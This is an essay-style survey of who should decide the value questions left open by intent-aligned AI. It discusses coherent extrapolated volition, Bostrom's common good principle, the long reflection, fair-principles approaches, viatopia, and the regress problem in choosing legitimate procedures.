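# Who should decide the value questions that intent-aligned AI leaves to humans

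## What intent-aligned AI leaves for people to decide

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed this definition in 2018. It separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right. An intent-aligned AI can still serve a foolish or cruel purpose, because the purpose comes from the operator. Somebody therefore has to decide what such systems are for and whom they should serve. These are value questions, meaning questions about what is good, right or fair that facts alone do not settle. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about who should answer them and whether anyone should do so soon.

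### What the definition leaves open

Christiano explained intent alignment using the example of a human assistant. An assistant who tries hard to do what an employer wants is aligned with that employer, even if the assistant misreads an instruction or fails to foresee a side effect. An assistant who buys apples, thinking the employer likes them, is mistaken but still aligned if the employer prefers oranges. Because the definition concerns motives, knowledge and skill make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. An aligned AI can also make moral mistakes, and correcting them is part of alignment only if the operator wants them corrected.

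An engineer could fully achieve intent alignment without learning what the operator ought to want. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) points out that people form intentions from bad information or bad reasoning, and that some people intend harm. Designers may therefore have reason to limit the role of intentions, even if an AI follows them well. Having the AI follow the wishes its operator would have if rational and well informed would not rule out harmful goals. Gabriel cites David Hume's point that a person with full information and sound reasoning about means could still have any goal, including destroying themselves or others.

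The definition also leaves open who the operator should be. In 2021, on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Christiano described an aligned system as one that tries to do what "you" want and, a few sentences later, what "we" want. The switch is harmless in conversation, but a designer has to choose, because a system that serves one user will often act differently from one that serves everybody. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct goals for AI systems from social ones, and intent alignment concerns the direct goals. The person or body an AI is designed to serve is usually called its principal.

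Christiano at first called many of the problems outside the definition much less urgent. He later withdrew the remark, agreeing that a definition should not settle which problems matter most.

### Why postpone the answers

Deferral means leaving a value question for people to deliberate on later instead of building an answer into the AI. The deliberator is the person or group whose considered judgement then settles the question.

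One motive for democratic approaches is uncertainty about the right answers. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, start from the fact that reasonable people, and whole moral theories, disagree about which reasons count and how much each weighs. This disagreement should make people doubt their own answers and leave them unsure whether a correct answer exists, whether there is only one, and how anyone would recognise it. A designer who knew the truth could justify an AI's rules by pointing to it. Without that knowledge, the designer faces what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap. Democratic approaches try to fill it with the political justification that the people affected by the rules had a say in them.

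That argument is a more direct case for consulting people than for waiting. The case for waiting rests on past moral errors. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment*, Gabriel warned against tying AI too narrowly to present-day morality, which probably contains mistakes, and suggested that even a worldwide consensus may have been wrong in the past. A powerful AI loyal to the common morality of 1700 would probably have protected slavery. *For A Deep Reflection* extends this concern to space, arguing that humanity should reflect before it spreads across the cosmos and transforms it, and should not let private actors' unplanned decisions settle the matter.

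Deferring value questions is not entirely neutral, though, because the choice of training method can favour some values before anyone has deliberated. Gabriel doubts what he calls the simple thesis, the idea that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then load in whatever values people choose. His example is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. The method resembles utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Rights, which forbid some acts however much happiness they would produce, may be harder to express this way. Developers now also train models on lists of principles in ordinary language, which can include rights, so this particular obstacle has probably shrunk, but the general concern remains.

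Deliberation can also go wrong by itself. Christiano said on the AXRP podcast that he feared for how humanity will work out what it wants, especially if machines do much of the thinking. Humanity gets few tries, and there is nobody outside it to notice a mistake and restart the process. By then, people who have gone down a bad path will be happy with where they are.

### What AI could add to reflection

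Reflection is the thinking, learning and arguing by which people revise what they value. Estimates of how long it would take have become much shorter. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, recalls that in 2018 the philosopher William MacAskill pictured ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. By 2026, in Torges's impression, people in the field took seriously the idea that weeks or months might be enough. The estimates changed because people now assume that AI will do most of the reflecting.

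Torges agrees that AI can speed up learning, where there are facts to find, because it can produce arguments and evidence in parallel and very fast. But Torges argues that changing what one values is a different process, called "becoming", which runs at the speed of a human life. Suppose an AI simulates a woman's future reflection and reports that she would come to value a certain crystalline structure above everything else. She does not value it now, and the report will not make her value it. Simulations that started her reflection differently might produce other reports, and choosing among them is again a value question. The one exception Torges admits is that learning alone would be enough if moral facts exist and grasping them is by itself overwhelmingly motivating.

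Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition relies heavily on prediction, since the AI acts on what humanity would want if it knew more and had grown up further together. A newer proposal, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), does not rely on this prediction. It would give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that sometimes change their priorities in response to moral argument, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested.

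Even if people hand value questions to an AI, somebody must still choose the AI, judge the tests and decide whether humans may take control back. Torges's essay, published by the research group Forethought, emphasizes the first of these decisions. One AI would carry out a person's present values, another the values that person would hold after long reflection, and a third the moral facts, whether or not the person liked them. An AI could choose among these for the person only if someone had already decided to trust it. People might therefore choose a handoff, but they would still have to deliberate about whether to make it.

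### Good, legitimate and obeyed

People who argue that a particular body should decide a value question may mean that it would reach a good answer, that it has the right to decide, or that others will accept its decision. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

Legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to decide for others. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) distinguishes it from the quality of the outcome, noting that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms, so a process can have democratic standing and still produce bad rules. Gabriel told the Future of Life Institute that even a justified belief in the true moral theory would not give a person the right to impose it, least of all through a technology able to reshape the world.

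Philosophers disagree about whether just institutions can lack legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) reports that for John Rawls, institutions can be legitimate but unjust, while just institutions are always legitimate. Philip Pettit rejects the second claim, holding that a state lacks legitimacy if it imposes a just order in an improper way. A company that trained a fair AI system without asking anyone would fail Pettit's standard, and inspecting the system's behaviour would not reveal the failure.

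People may obey a ruler from fear or habit, and political philosophers call such a ruler a de facto authority. Recognition, the belief among subjects that a ruler holds power rightfully, is more than obedience but less than a right to rule. Max Weber, a founder of sociology, called this belief "legitimacy", and so does Abiri (2026) in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. Abiri's main evidence is social media. Platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public came to question why a handful of firms should set the terms. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, could make those decisions less arbitrary but could not explain why Meta should have the power to make them.

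Abiri concludes that the public could reject even a perfectly benevolent AI. Extending the argument from platforms to AI relies on a fairly close analogy, since AI developers are also private firms that write rules for other people. However, public recognition does not prove a right to decide, because propaganda can produce it. A designer needs scrutiny of the answers as evidence of their quality, some form of authorisation as evidence of legitimacy, and surveys or records of compliance as evidence of acceptance.

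### Four deliberators and four tests

The main candidates for the role of deliberator are individual operators, AI developers, national governments, and humanity through a collective process.

Christiano's plan for separating deliberation from competition relies on individual operators each settling value questions for the systems they run. Developers already settle many of these questions. Abiri notes that the makers of the most advanced models fix in advance the "constitutions" and guardrails that shape speech and access across the world. Governments have courts, taxes and police, and some have elections, but each answers to one population while the effects of AI cross borders. Gabriel's interview describes one way humanity as a whole might act, through a human parliament that gives AI systems clear advice on values, but no such parliament exists.

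Four tests apply to each candidate. The test of legitimacy is whether it has the right to decide for the people its decision binds. The test of fairness is how it treats them, and a body with every right to decide can still be unfair if it ignores a minority. Gabriel thinks fairness is the central task because reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morality and need a way of choosing principles that does not simply impose some people's views on the rest.

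The next test is the effect on power concentration, in which a few people can impose their will on the rest without check. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections and that the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion, but that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1%. Intent-aligned AI could concentrate power further because it obeys, whereas rulers and owners have always needed workers, officials and soldiers, who could refuse. Christiano expects that, without great care, AI systems will come to run most of the militaries that matter.

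The last test is whether later people can undo a mistake. A decision or arrangement they cannot undo is a lock-in. Christiano's worry about contented victims makes this test harder to apply, since the absence of complaints proves little. It is better to ask whether dissenters keep enough freedom and resources to show that another arrangement would work.

The tests can conflict. For example, a world body that every country had authorised might be more legitimate than any company but also concentrate more power than any company could.

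### A test question: artificial minds

The differences between the candidates become clear when we ask whether anyone may create very large numbers of artificial minds that might be conscious, and whether those minds would get a vote.

In a 2020 article, Gabriel asked whether AI should serve only people now alive, or also future people, animals and other sentient life. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill considered a society of humans and trillions of AI beings and said, "I have no clue what that good society looks like." A 2026 Forethought podcast discussed political rights for digital minds as one form that a handoff to AI might take.

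Who decides and what they decide depend on each other. If somebody created a trillion digital minds and gave each one vote, the world's roughly eight billion humans would cast fewer than one vote in a hundred, and whoever shaped the new voters' opinions could win any election. If the minds were conscious but had no vote, more than 99% of the population would have no say in the rules it lived under. Either outcome would be hard to reverse. Switching the minds off might amount to mass killing, and if they could vote, they could block any attempt to take their votes away.

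The four deliberators have different reasons to approve or reject creating the minds. Individual operators would disagree, and the most permissive might prevail, because one willing person with enough computing power could create the minds. A developer that earns money by running copies of a model has an interest in permitting the copies and doubting that they are conscious. A government might forbid new voters in order to protect its electorate, or permit new minds for fear that a rival state will build them first. A collective process for humanity would have to decide whether the minds belong to the collective before counting their votes.

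### The order of the choices

A designer meets the choices in roughly this order, though a later choice can force a return to an earlier one.

1. What authorises the procedure. Whoever starts the deliberation needs some claim to do so, and writers disagree about whether the procedure must be in place before reflection begins.
2. Whom to include. Foreigners, future people, animals and artificial minds all have advocates.
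3. Who deliberates: individuals, developers, governments or humanity.
4. How to weight the voices, equally or with more for those whom others judge competent.
5. How to divide resources among people who still disagree after reflection. They could take equal shares, or bargain from whatever power each already holds.
6. What to leave to smaller communities, and whether people who reject a community's rules can get out.

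## The answers alignment thinkers have given

Since 2004, several writers on AI have proposed who should settle the value questions that an aligned AI leaves open. They mostly agree that its builders should not simply give it their own values, but disagree about whose judgement should replace the builders' and whether people who thought long and well enough would come to want the same things.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

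Yudkowsky (2004) gave an early and detailed answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would choose if they knew more, on harder matters too.

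Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to humanity. A very powerful AI would act on the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster, had become the kind of people they hope to be, and had matured together for longer. Knowing more corrects factual mistakes, such as Fred's. Thinking faster stands for better reasoning in general. The third condition excludes desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that Steve is dangerous. Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The last condition requires the AI to model people living among others, because the people around them affect who they become.

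The AI would act only where the extrapolated wishes cohere, which depends on how strong and clear they are as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also thought that steering humanity towards one particular future should require more agreement than preventing a particular future. But while revising the essay, he moved these rules out of the starting procedure and treated them as guesses about a good later arrangement.

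Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, uses examples to show how an AI built on it should respond to agreement and disagreement. Nearly everyone would want to avoid being killed by an AI that turns all matter into paperclips, so the AI built on the proposal should prevent that. People would go on disagreeing about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone. If it found no agreement about anything, it should shut down safely and its designers should think again.

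### Why every living person gets a vote

Yudkowsky calls AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He defends this with a test of impartiality, in which a man called Dennis thinks it fair that Dennis should own the world. Other people may advise the programmer on what rule to follow, but the programmer deletes each adviser's own name from their advice before reading it. Nobody except Dennis then has a reason to recommend Dennis's rule.

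Yudkowsky extends the point to people with opposed moralities by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are able to build a safe superintelligence. They keep their usual morals, but they know they make mistakes and fear ruining the future of Islam. To find safeguards, they ask what they would tell an atheistic American Jew who was building the same machine. He would ignore an instruction to implement the Qur'an, so they need advice that he could accept and that would still rescue him from deep errors. They could tell him to distrust his present self, to extrapolate a wiser one, and to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Having found good general advice, they should follow it themselves. Yudkowsky puts himself in the American's place and does the same.

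Yudkowsky also wanted CEV to give people no motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions. If the first team to finish writes in its own values, every rival has a reason to race or sabotage it. If every team would build the same CEV, it matters much less who finishes first. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether two careful teams would really have nothing to fight over. The argument also works only on people who already doubt their own values. A government certain of its doctrine would see no need for a design its enemies could also accept.

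Including all living humans leaves out animals, the dead and any minds elsewhere in the universe. The Arbital page argues that if animals ought to have a say, humans who knew more would probably realise it and grant them one, and that giving animals votes from the start could make a mistake permanent. But the page concedes that the same reasoning would let the AI's builders extrapolate only themselves and trust their wiser selves to include everyone else.

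The boundary therefore rests mostly on the political argument that living people, unlike animals and the dead, can support a project, allow it or turn against it. "Everyone alive" is also supposed to be a Schelling point, an option people settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Small children and uncontacted tribes have no power over the project either, but they will live in the future it shapes, and ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead.

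An unsigned comment below the page disputes the Schelling point. One person might want equal weight for everyone alive, a rich person might want weight to follow present influence, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. The commenter adds that equal votes would sharply reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator, which seems a poor way to avoid conflict with them. This is a good objection to the argument from peace, since avoiding conflict may require giving powerful people more than equal weight. It does little to weaken the argument from fairness, because losing influence isn't unfair to people who had no right to it.

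### The Last Judge and the selfish majority

Yudkowsky was unsure whether anyone should inspect the result before the AI acts on it. Inspectors today might block moral progress because it horrified them, as much of the America of 2000 would have horrified an American of 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. But without an inspection, a technical error could go unnoticed until it was too late.

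Yudkowsky's compromise is a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The programmers may also switch the AI off before it starts irrevocably, but they may not steer it. Unlimited attempts would amount to steering, because the programmers could keep rejecting outcomes until they got one they liked, so he would allow about three. Choosing one outcome from three gives the programmers log₂ 3, or roughly 1.6, bits of influence over the future, and choosing from sixteen would give them four.

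Yudkowsky described a hard case the judge might face, in which only 20% of people turn out to care about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% could disenfranchise that minority. They could also let anyone with enough computing power create conscious minds and torture them. The selfish voters would lose nothing under such a rule, and the victims could not vote because they would not yet exist. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but refused to rule it out with a built-in list of rights. He expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten, and he thought imposing them would be a way of taking over the world.

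The Arbital page proposes a check by the project's contributors. The AI first extrapolates everyone's judgement, then extrapolates the contributors' judgement separately and lets their extrapolated selves approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI repeats the process for all humans but removes the parts of people's extrapolated judgement that would ignore others if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject the second result too, the AI shuts down.

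This would protect the minority in Yudkowsky's example if the contributors belonged to it. It would also give the contributors a veto that nobody else has. A veto is less dangerous than the power to write the rules, but after a shutdown the contributors would still have the technology and would decide what to try next.

CEV does reasonably well on fairness among living humans but less well on legitimacy. Predicting that people would consent is not the same as getting their consent, and a person who disliked the outcome would have no one to appeal to. Yudkowsky accepted part of this, writing that a CEV would have no moral authority and that building one was just his attempt not to be a jerk.

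### Bostrom's common good principle

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom placed CEV in a wider family of proposals he called indirect normativity. Designers specify a process for finding values, rather than the values themselves, and leave the AI to carry it out. Bostrom observed that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. A designer who picks a theory today will therefore probably pick a false one.

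CEV is one such process. Another is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is. Nobody votes in this process, and humanity might not like the result. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, the AI might have to turn all matter into pleasure, including the matter in human bodies. Bostrom therefore considered a third option, in which the AI does what humanity's CEV prefers among the actions that morality permits.

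Indirect normativity postpones only some value questions. Before the AI can begin, someone must decide whose views it consults, how it measures them and how it combines them. Different answers can lead to different futures.

Bostrom's common good principle holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He hoped developers would commit to it early, while nobody knew who would build superintelligence first and promising to share meant giving up little. Under the principle, a company could keep all its profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and divide the rest equally among all people.

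A company could keep that promise, and so spread wealth, while still making every important decision itself, including which ideals count as widely shared.

### The long reflection

MacAskill and Toby Ord, another philosopher, want people to do the reflecting themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three stages. Humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, then spends a long period working out what kind of future is best, and only then starts creating it. Philosophers would play a central part in the second stage, called the long reflection, along with people from many other disciplines, and ordinary life would continue during the debate. Ord wants respect for all perspectives but puts even more weight on rigour, because the conclusions would have to hold up for the rest of history. Everyone could therefore take part, but the quality of arguments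 would count for more than the number of people who accept them. Ord does not name a body with the right to declare the debate finished.

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the idea in a 2021 blog post. He argued that small everyday choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that are too difficult to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far more control than preventing a nuclear war, and only a world government with a stifling grip on society could do it. People who grew up under that government would get used to a static world and might come to regard it as ideal. If ending the reflection took a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely, producing the kind of lock-in that the policy was meant to avoid.

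Defenders of the reflection can narrow what it forbids. *For A Deep Reflection*, for instance, is mainly about humanity's spread into space. A ban on settling other star systems would leave most of life on Earth unaffected, but someone would still have to be able to stop every rocket from every country. Hanson's world government would therefore still be needed, though with narrower powers.

MacAskill gave a different reply in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He treats the long reflection as an ideal and proposes a more modest goal, a "morally exploratory world" of many different societies, with free debate and migration between them so that better ideas could gradually win. He admits that this involves a paradox, because people might have to lock in some institutions, such as free speech, to prevent a worse lock-in.

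Some people now expect AI to shorten the reflection to months. That would make Hanson's objection much weaker, because a short pause needs less policing than a long one. His worry about who could end the pause would remain, and most people would have less time to follow the debate.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel sees fairness as the central task. In the 2020 article he argues that designers should look for principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral differences, because evidence and reasoning would probably not persuade everyone to accept a moral theory, even if it were true.

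Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for agreement that people reach for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they hold life sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state. Rights against violence have wide support but leave many decisions open, such as which goals an AI should prioritise. Rights to food or health care give more guidance but have less support. He also cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but differed on what the principles meant. Few of the documents came from Africa, Latin America or Central Asia.

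Another way is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want safe systems and, more tentatively, human control and special attention to the worst off. The last way is to combine people's actual views, through votes or other rules. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, so every such rule has some defect. But voting has an advantage over the veil because real people endorse the result.

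Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling apply this view to intent alignment in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that neither following human intentions nor being "helpful, honest and harmless" is an adequate standard for AI, because both give too little guidance when several parties have a stake and both rest on the wrong kind of justification. Even if an AI that screens tenants follows the landlord's intentions perfectly, rejected applicants are still owed a justification. Gabriel and Keeling would have developers align AI with principles that result from a fair process and that the people affected could accept.

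Developers do not yet have a good way to settle contested value questions. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examined three methods: collecting moral judgements from the public, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it on a written constitution. They concluded that when reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to believe that a model's controversial answers are correct, or gives those answers enough political legitimacy to make up for the doubt.

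The fair-principles view also has a problem, because people disagree about fairness as well as morality. A vote could produce different principles from a choice behind the veil of ignorance, so somebody has to pick the method. Still, people often accept a procedure whose results they dislike, as election losers regularly do, so agreement on a method may be easier to get than agreement on values.

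### Whether reflection would bring people together

Yudkowsky offered some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on errors of fact or reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up. But he acknowledged that humanity might not want anything coherent.

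In *An even deeper atheism* (January 2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions the hope that people's values would converge on reflection by applying an argument about AI to humans. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile. If an AI had nearly all human values but lacked boredom, it might fill the universe with one perfect experience repeated forever. Two sets of values can agree in familiar situations but conflict in extreme ones, and a powerful optimiser pushes towards extremes. Carlsmith asks why small differences between humans would not have the same effect. Classical utilitarians want the most happiness and negative utilitarians want the least suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Many people also care mostly about themselves and their families, and reflection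 may not change that. Carlsmith calls the idea that people would reliably converge "convenient" and says that its supporters have not yet defended it.

The argument's logical conclusion is that no one can trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self. Carlsmith does not hold this view, and thinks many humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that cared only about paperclips.

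Readers on the forum LessWrong answered Carlsmith in a comment thread that opens with *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*. One commenter imagines a world where everyone wants food and nobody cares whether others starve. These people share no goal, but all could support building an AI that feeds everyone. A plan can include a person's values without being controlled by them. Another commenter notes that people often want others to get what those others want. If that wish survived reflection, a person with great power would protect other people's values as well as their own. The commenter thinks this is plausible only for the right person.

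The food example works because food can be divided. A person who wants no animal anywhere to suffer cannot be satisfied with a share of the universe, because they also care what happens in the rest of it. Inclusion therefore works well for selfish disagreements but less well for moral ones.

The commenters also argued about whether Yudkowsky assumes convergence. Some thought his later writing on ethics does assume it, while others pointed out that CEV shuts down if people's wishes fail to cohere. The shutdown makes failure safer without making success more likely. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* flatly denies that all human values would converge.

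Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, doubts that most people reflect in the way these proposals need. In Wei Dai's view, morality is largely a status game in which people display the moral beliefs that earn respect in their group, and rarely admit it because doing so would lower their status. Philosophers who suspect their values are wrong and want to correct them by argument are unusual. If so, helping everyone think faster might make people better at the game, and some of them would want a world with inferiors to look down on. Status may instead affect only what people profess, while their real values are more stable. Extrapolation would then remove the influence of status, but people's real values might be no kinder than the ones they profess.

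### MacAskill's viatopia

MacAskill's recent work relies less on general agreement. In Forethought's 2025 *Better Futures* essays, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that the best futures are a narrow target, because a society could be rich, peaceful and free and still miss most of the value it could have achieved through one moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. They think it unlikely that most people would both find the right moral view and act on it. They see more hope in partial agreement, where some people pursue what is good and trade with the rest.

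MacAskill calls the resulting goal viatopia, a state of society from which people can steer towards a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Viatopia need not be ideal itself, but it would face little risk of catastrophe, keep many options open, let different moral outlooks flourish and make major decisions carefully.

Wei Dai objects that viatopia would need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy should work. People would have to know the right way to reflect on values, and the solution would have to be convincing enough for everyone to accept. MacAskill could answer that trade lets people cooperate without settling this. But someone must still judge whether a society is on course, and people who disagree about the destination will often disagree about that too. In describing viatopia, MacAskill also says more about the conditions for good decisions than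 about who makes them.

### Whom the answers include and what they assume

These answers differ in how well they work if people still disagree after reflection. An AI running CEV would do little or shut down, and a long reflection might never end. Gabriel's approach works best here because it assumes moral disagreement from the start, though it requires people to accept a common procedure. Christiano's plan to have individuals reflect separately and Jan Leike's plan to have AI simulate public deliberation are also meant to work without prior agreement on values.

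| Answer | Whom it includes | What it assumes about convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | All living humans, through an AI's model of what they would want | Reflection produces enough agreement for the AI to act on |
| Common good principle | All humans as beneficiaries, with developers applying the principle | People already share some ethical ideals |
| Long reflection | Anyone who joins the debate, with good arguments counting most | Long debate leads to a lasting verdict |
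| Fair principles | The people whom AI affects, through consensus, hypothetical choice or voting | People keep disagreeing about morality but can agree on rules for AI |
| Viatopia | Many moral outlooks, with no fixed electorate | Some people converge on good values and trade with the rest |

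## Whether the procedure must be chosen before reflection begins

Nearly all of these answers depend on a procedure, such as a vote, a debate or an AI's model of what people would want. Even the choice of voting rule can change the result. The mathematician Donald Saari showed that one set of ballots for three candidates can produce up to seven different rankings, depending on how many points each place on the ballot is worth. Whoever picks the procedure therefore has some power over the outcome, and others can question their right to pick it.

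### The regress of procedures

The difficulty arises in four steps.

1. A collective answer to a value question binds people who reject it, so it needs a legitimate procedure behind it.
2. Several procedures are available, and facts alone do not settle which is fair. Choosing one is a value question.
3. By the first step, that choice needs a legitimate procedure of its own.
4. So does the choice of that earlier procedure, and so on without end.

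If legitimacy can only come from an earlier legitimate decision, no decision is legitimate, because there is no first one.

*The Logic of Legitimacy* (Zurn 2010) discusses two versions of this regress from American legal theory. Frank Michelman considers a convention that writes a democratic constitution. The convention needs rules about membership, agenda and voting, and a consistent democrat will want the people to approve those rules by a vote, which also needs rules. Randy Barnett finds the same circle in theories based on consent. A state that tells people to consent or leave already claims the authority that their consent is supposed to create.

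Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a related problem in *The Social Contract* (1762). He argued that people must be public-spirited to choose good laws, but that they become public-spirited by living under such laws. His solution was the lawgiver, an exceptionally wise person who drafts the laws but has no power to enact them. The people vote freely on the draft, but they cannot yet follow the lawgiver's reasons, so he wins them over by claiming that the laws come from the gods.

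Rousseau worried mainly about competence, while Michelman's regress concerns authority. Political theorists call the second problem the paradox of the founding. Olson writes in *Paradoxes of Constitutional Democracy* that the procedures that would make a democratic constitution legitimate cannot generate themselves. An AI lawgiver could draft better rules than any convention, but people would still need a rule for ratifying the draft. An adviser who persuades people without giving them reasons they can follow also endangers reflection.

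The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ended the regress by requiring unanimity, because if everyone accepts a rule, nobody has imposed it. But eight billion people will not all agree on a rule, and requiring unanimity gives each of them a veto, so those who benefit from the present arrangement can keep it by refusing every alternative.

A 2022 survey gives some support to the hope that people who disagree about a moral question could agree on a method for settling it. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 online workers in the United States, of whom about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral and about 45% strongly disagreed. They then described seven ways of making social policy, including democracy, expert debate and long thought, and asked respondents to imagine them in a wiser future society. Even when told that the result would contradict their own view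 on abortion, respondents on average approved of every method except asking friends and family.

The evidence is modest. The sample was not representative, people tend to agree with survey statements, and most respondents expected the methods to move society towards their own views. They also approved of six methods, which does little to show which one to use when two of them conflict.

### A starting procedure that can rewrite itself

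Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would begin with a rough program, which he calls the initial dynamic. It only has to work well enough to determine what program humanity would prefer. It could then replace itself with a better way of extrapolating wishes, with a legislature, or with no AI at all. The initial dynamic needs less justification than a final procedure would, because its designers claim only that it can find a better one.

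People can ask which definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, and then ask the selves who are wiser by that definition to improve it. This avoids one kind of circularity, because asking which definition they would choose if they were wiser would require them to have the definition already.

The method works only if later procedures can reverse every step the first one takes. This is why Yudkowsky moved his rules about weighing agreement out of the starting procedure. Those rules required compromise, and if people must compromise even on whether to stop compromising, they may never be able to stop. He therefore wanted to let a strong enough majority rewrite the rules completely.

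He also conceded that the starting point may matter. Different reasonable starting programs might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." A procedure that can rewrite itself can also remove its ability to do so. Yudkowsky guessed that CEV's successor might contain a bill of rights that bound people forever, even if they later changed their minds.

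Economists have studied which voting rules survive when people can use them to vote for a replacement. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) call a constitution self-stable if a society using its rules would not vote to change it. They found that if every vote counts equally and the same rule governs both ordinary decisions and changes to the rule, only simple majority is self-stable.

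That result is encouraging for supporters of democracy, but it depends on ruling out unequal votes. Gafni (2025) allows them in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*. Only dictatorship survives in one version of the model, where each voter is equally likely to favour or oppose any future measure and voters who are indifferent to a change may vote for it.

A case with three voters shows how this happens. Under majority rule, Ann, Ben and Cara each get the result they want three times out of four. Ann and Ben could vote for a new rule that passes any measure either of them supports. Both would still get their way three times out of four, so neither has a reason to refuse. But Cara's vote would no longer count, so she would get the result she wants only by chance, half the time. Ann could then make herself dictator, because the new rule lets her pass any measure on her own.

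If Ann and Ben keep the old rule whenever they are indifferent, majority rule among the three survives. Voters who look ahead may also refuse the first step. When Gafni modelled such voters in groups of four and five, some rules that served the group better became stable as well. The model shows that a rule open to revision can lead to one that only the ruler can revise. It does not refute CEV, because it assumes that people vote only to win more votes, whereas CEV extrapolates wiser people.

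Requiring broader agreement to change the rules than to make ordinary decisions helps keep the rules stable. In the same model, majority rule among an odd number of voters is stable if any change to it must be unanimous. However, a unanimity requirement would protect a dictatorship equally well.

### From collective to individual choice

People could also choose a first procedure that lets them switch to many others later. Yudkowsky argued on this basis against having each person's AI follow that person's wishes. He thought this might be a good final arrangement but a bad first one. People using a collective procedure can later decide to give everyone a domain of their own. But if AIs enforce separate domains from the start, nobody has the power to revise the rules between domains, and the programmers' mistakes become permanent.

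One possible mistake concerns who counts as an individual. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that followed only the baby's wishes might prevent it from growing up. Yudkowsky was not certain that this would be wrong, but he did not want the starting program to decide the question. He added that if people could move from individual to collective choice but not back, he would start with individuals.

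The table applies his test to four starting procedures.

| Starting procedure | Moves its rules allow | What could block them |
|---|---|---|
| Each person decides for themselves | Any group can pool its decisions by agreement | Anyone who refuses to join stays outside |
| One developer decides | It can hand power to individuals, governments or a world vote | It may prefer to keep power, and nobody can compel it |
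| Each national government decides | Governments can form a world body by treaty or give power to their citizens | Some states may stay out, and rulers may fear losing office |
| Humanity decides by majority | It can give power to states, communities or individuals | The majority may want to go on ruling the minority |

A single developer has the most freedom to change the arrangement, because it can adopt any other without asking anyone. But it may also be the least likely to do so. In Gafni's model, a dictator already wins every decision and can gain nothing from a change. Freedom to change the arrangement therefore matters little unless the people who hold power want to change it or others can make them.

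This weakens Yudkowsky's asymmetry. Individuals can build collective institutions by contract. Zurn describes them first agreeing unanimously to form a community, then adopting decision rules, and then creating offices under those rules. But they cannot bind people who refuse. A majority can give up its power over individuals but may not want to. Either move can fail because someone expects to lose by it.

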